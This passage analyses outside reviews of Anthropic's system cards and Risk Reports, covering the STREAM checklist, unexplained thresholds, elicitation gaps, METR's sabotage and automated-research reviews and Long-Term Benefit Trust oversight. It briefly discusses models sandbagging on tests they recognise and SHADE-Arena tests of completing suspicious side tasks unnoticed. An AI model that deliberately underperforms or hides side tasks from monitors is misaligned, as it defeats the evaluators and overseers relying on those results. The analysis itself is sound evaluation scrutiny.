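The incidents also exposed a weakness in judging models by comparison. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 that rating and Opus 5 showed no new worrying traits. Within a month, Anthropic was less sure of its judgement about misalignment in general, which weakened one of the reasons for Opus 5's rating even though the model had not changed.

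Anthropic also worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, both currently and retroactively, because contractors' conversations had lacked biological filters. The Next Web dates that gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the safeguards, to April 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 during that period.

The gap did not affect ordinary customers, but it shows how a risk estimate can depend on a safeguard that isn't working. If the classifiers stopped 90% of dangerous attempts, to use an invented figure, someone with unfiltered access would be ten times as likely to succeed as someone who had to get past them. None of the capability tests in the cards could have revealed the gap, because Anthropic deliberately ran the important ones without safeguards.

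In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of the new reports and had been wrong. He said that Anthropic had disclosed much that it did not have to, some of it alarming, and that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. His overall view of the company improved moderately, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst.

The old ASL determinations had no obvious place for this kind of news, because a model was under either ASL-2 or ASL-3, and a fault in its safeguards or growing doubt about its aims would not have changed the label. The ratings can record a small deterioration, but Anthropic did not tie any rating to a set of safeguards when it announced the Risk Reports. The policy requires Anthropic to publish the next report by mid-February 2027.

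## Outside reviews of whether the cards support their conclusions

A system card can reach the right conclusion by a weak argument, so several outsiders have examined whether the published evidence supports the company's conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) concluded that for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it mostly does not. He runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, and published his review less than three weeks after the Claude 4 card. He mainly objected that the companies reported results that often looked strong without explaining why those results meant that a model was safe.

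Stein-Perlman relied on his own judgement. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scoring the Claude 4 card, OpenAI's report on its o3 model and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a 28-item checklist they had helped to write. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) explains that outsiders often can't judge the quality of chemical and biological tests because developers publish too little about them. The checklist covers how a test relates to a threat, how the developer built and marked it, how testers drew out the model's ability, how the model and people scored, and how the developer interpreted the results.

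For most tests, two of the three researchers judged each item separately, and then all three resolved any disagreements. The researchers also invited the companies' safety teams to object. The standard was published after all three reports, so none of the companies could have been trying to meet it.

| | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable items at least partly met | At most 11 of 23 on any test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
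| Expert score on VCT (virology troubleshooting) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals on VCT | No | No | Yes |
| Example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

On this measure, the Claude 4 card was roughly as informative as OpenAI's report and more informative than Google's. For 16 of the 23 items, at least one of the three reports met the item fully or partly, so each company could have improved its report considerably by copying the others. All three companies also reported more than some rivals. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but published no results.

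STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, not whether the model is safe. This version also leaves out expert red-teaming and trials with people, the evidence that most clearly distinguished Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. Readers can therefore learn little about the strongest part of the Claude 4 card from its score of 11 out of 23.

### Unexplained thresholds

Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 without explaining what most of its thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on. This is largely right, since readers have to infer that Anthropic gave more weight to the human trial and the red-teaming than to Sonnet 4's virology scores.

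He called the thresholds in the weapons-planning trial and the weapons-knowledge questions "absurd". That is fair for the trial's upper thresholds, which no score could have reached, but too strong for the knowledge questions, where the threshold was high but reachable.

One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended very high thresholds, arguing that current tests require little long-term memory and no learning on the job, so a model can do much better on them than in real work. That is a good reason to set a threshold above the level that looks dangerous from test scores alone. But Anthropic would need to make this argument in the card and estimate the gap between test and real-world performance before anyone could judge a particular threshold.

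The cyber results in the Claude 4 card are harder to defend. Anthropic named two groups of network-attack exercises as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. In one group, Opus 4 solved two of four challenges and Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. For the other group, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 did generally better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them. Anthropic did not report Opus 4's score on these networks or say what score would have been alarming.

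OpenAI's reports have the same fault. The company argued that its models did not succeed "sufficiently" at professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them.

Anthropic later explained its biological thresholds better, as in the expert trials of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it did not do the same for cyber.

### What result would have changed the decision

Even when the threshold for each test is well explained, readers can't tell from it how the results combine. STREAM therefore asks for "falsification" conditions, the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing thresholds for individual tests but found no falsification conditions in any of the three reports.

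Anthropic could have written a rule for when Sonnet 4 would need ASL-3. In an invented example, ASL-3 would apply if the ratio in the planning trial exceeded 2.8, or if the red-teamers found a substantial increase in risk and both virology scores exceeded 50%. Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70 and the red-teamers found no such increase, so it would have stayed at ASL-2 despite its virology scores. Readers could then have debated the rule without having to guess what it was.

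Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together, as Anthropic prefers to do. They suggest that Anthropic publish a non-binding list of worrying results in advance. Anthropic would keep most of its flexibility, but it would have to explain itself if it saw those results and kept the lower standard anyway.

Stein-Perlman doubts that test results affect companies' safeguards much in practice. The Opus 4 decision partly supports this view, because Anthropic had planned to use ASL-3 before it finished testing. But Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 ASL-3 protection partly because of its test scores, which is evidence against his view.

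Anthropic has responded to this kind of complaint at least once. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the report on Claude Opus 4.6, asked Anthropic to specify which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, ideally as testable claims. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report in early March.

### Human baselines

Scores mean little without comparisons, and the Claude 4 card provided better comparisons than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report. Google's report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test.

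OpenAI used the same easier version for o3, in which a model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. When SecureBio later ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that had not shown up on the easier version. Anthropic used the harder version for Opus 4, which left more room for progress to show in its scores.

The Claude 4 card was weaker on the creative biology questions, which had no finished human baseline. STREAM also calls for reporting who the human participants were, how the developer recruited them and how it motivated them. If they made little effort, the baseline will be too low. When the developer is trying to rule out a dangerous capability, a low baseline mostly causes false alarms, but after several of these the developer may start to dismiss real warnings as saturation.

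This complaint applies less to the 2026 cards, in which Anthropic compared its models with biology PhDs and other leading professionals.

### Elicitation

Stein-Perlman's best example of poor elicitation comes from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for that model and 0.21 for its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the predecessor on the same tasks, which is 0.30 above Anthropic's score and ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models.

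Anthropic noted in the card that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why. If METR's methods had improved 3.7 Sonnet's score in the same proportion, it would have scored

0.24 × (0.51 / 0.21) ≈ 0.58

An expert solution scores 1, so Anthropic's conclusion would probably still have held. But the model would have been more than halfway to the expert level instead of a quarter of the way.

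The number of attempts a model is allowed matters just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A rise of that size can occur without any change in the model, because a model that succeeds in 15% of independent attempts has a 1 − 0.85^8 ≈ 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight.

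Stein-Perlman criticised Anthropic for allowing only one attempt at AI research tasks after earlier planning to allow ten. This criticism only partly applies to the Claude 4 card, where Anthropic reported the best of several runs for some of these tasks.

Anthropic said in October 2024 that it was tracking gaps in its elicitation, but no card gives the full details, so outsiders can't check how well this works. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers who fear helping attackers or competitors could show the details to an independent party, which would then publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice.

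During METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. The error made the model look more dangerous than it was, so it did not directly weaken the case for safety, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect other undetected errors in the report.

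Better prompting won't help if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a post that current tests of covert abilities are weak because models probably recognise them as tests and could sandbag, and because the tests may not elicit the models' full abilities. Outside reviewers face the same problem, and Redwood points out that METR's own first report on frontier risks also relies on claims that such assessments are reliable.

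### Anthropic as its own judge

Every card is a company's assessment of a product it wants to release. Readers can better allow for this if they know who did the testing, but *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access to the model they had. The Claude 4 card does better on some points, since Anthropic named Deloitte and disclosed what kind of access Deloitte's staff had.

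Outsiders also can't reproduce some results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that several headline results depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. It found similar practices across the industry, but also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training.

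METR's review of the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report is the best test of Anthropic's judgement of its own models. That section relied on much the same evidence as the Opus 4.6 card, especially the survey of 16 employees. For each main claim, METR assessed whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim.

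METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. It "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it relied only on that evidence. It was persuaded mainly by its own tests and by the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research after months of public use. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use in February, so METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion about the model much more than the reasoning behind its release.

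One of METR's objections was that a model could greatly accelerate AI progress without fully automating research. Progress could become dangerously fast if AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments, even if people still chose the research direction. Showing that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher does not rule this out.

The survey also had a flaw that only someone with access to the questions could have found. On the most important question, the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so the answers would have been the same whether sixteen employees each put the chance at 40% or at zero.

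METR also found that one of the five respondents who had first given a more worrying answer never directly withdrew it, but Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption. The mistake concerns one person, but it favoured the conclusion Anthropic needed, and the survey was Anthropic's main evidence.

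METR judged that Anthropic's public summaries of the survey and of its monitoring for faster research were generally consistent with what METR saw privately. It found some of the unpublished evidence more reassuring than the published case, including examples of mistakes by Opus 4.6 and the model's results on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview included evidence of both kinds. It presented the survey alongside examples of the model's shortcomings, the model's trajectory on the index and the results of external testing. The change may partly be a response to METR, which had sent its first list of objections on 25 March, but Anthropic may have already planned it.

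### External review under the policy

Anthropic's policy provides for review by outside parties and by its own Alignment Stress Testing team. Under a revised internal policy from February 2026, employees can also ask, without making a formal report, whether something might breach the policy.

Readers rarely see the internal team's criticism, but Anthropic did release the internal review of its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage with the announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had access to both redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could judge what Anthropic was withholding from the public.

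METR also reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It found all five redactions justified, though it thought Anthropic could have published some information from one of the passages with little downside. Anthropic revised the report in March in response to METR's criticism, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

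The reviewers were not fully independent of Anthropic. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could veto publication of either of METR's 2026 reviews. METR could say publicly that it was working on them, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. METR reworded one minor point about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review on automated research. METR wants future agreements to cover only the redaction of sensitive information.

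Since 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports, and Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. When review is voluntary, a company can choose a lenient reviewer or none at all. The Trust's powers address this weakness, but only if the Trust uses them. Mowshowitz reports that the Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 Risk Report, and thinks it should request one next time. The August report would have been a good candidate because Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings in it.

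The Trust's new powers also apply to Risk Reports rather than system cards. When Anthropic releases a model between two reports, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, outside scrutiny of the model's card depends on what Anthropic arranges. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed outside testing of autonomy but not of weapons risk.

Even a thorough review may come too late to affect a release. METR began its official review of the automated research section on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had also given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review explicitly did not cover.
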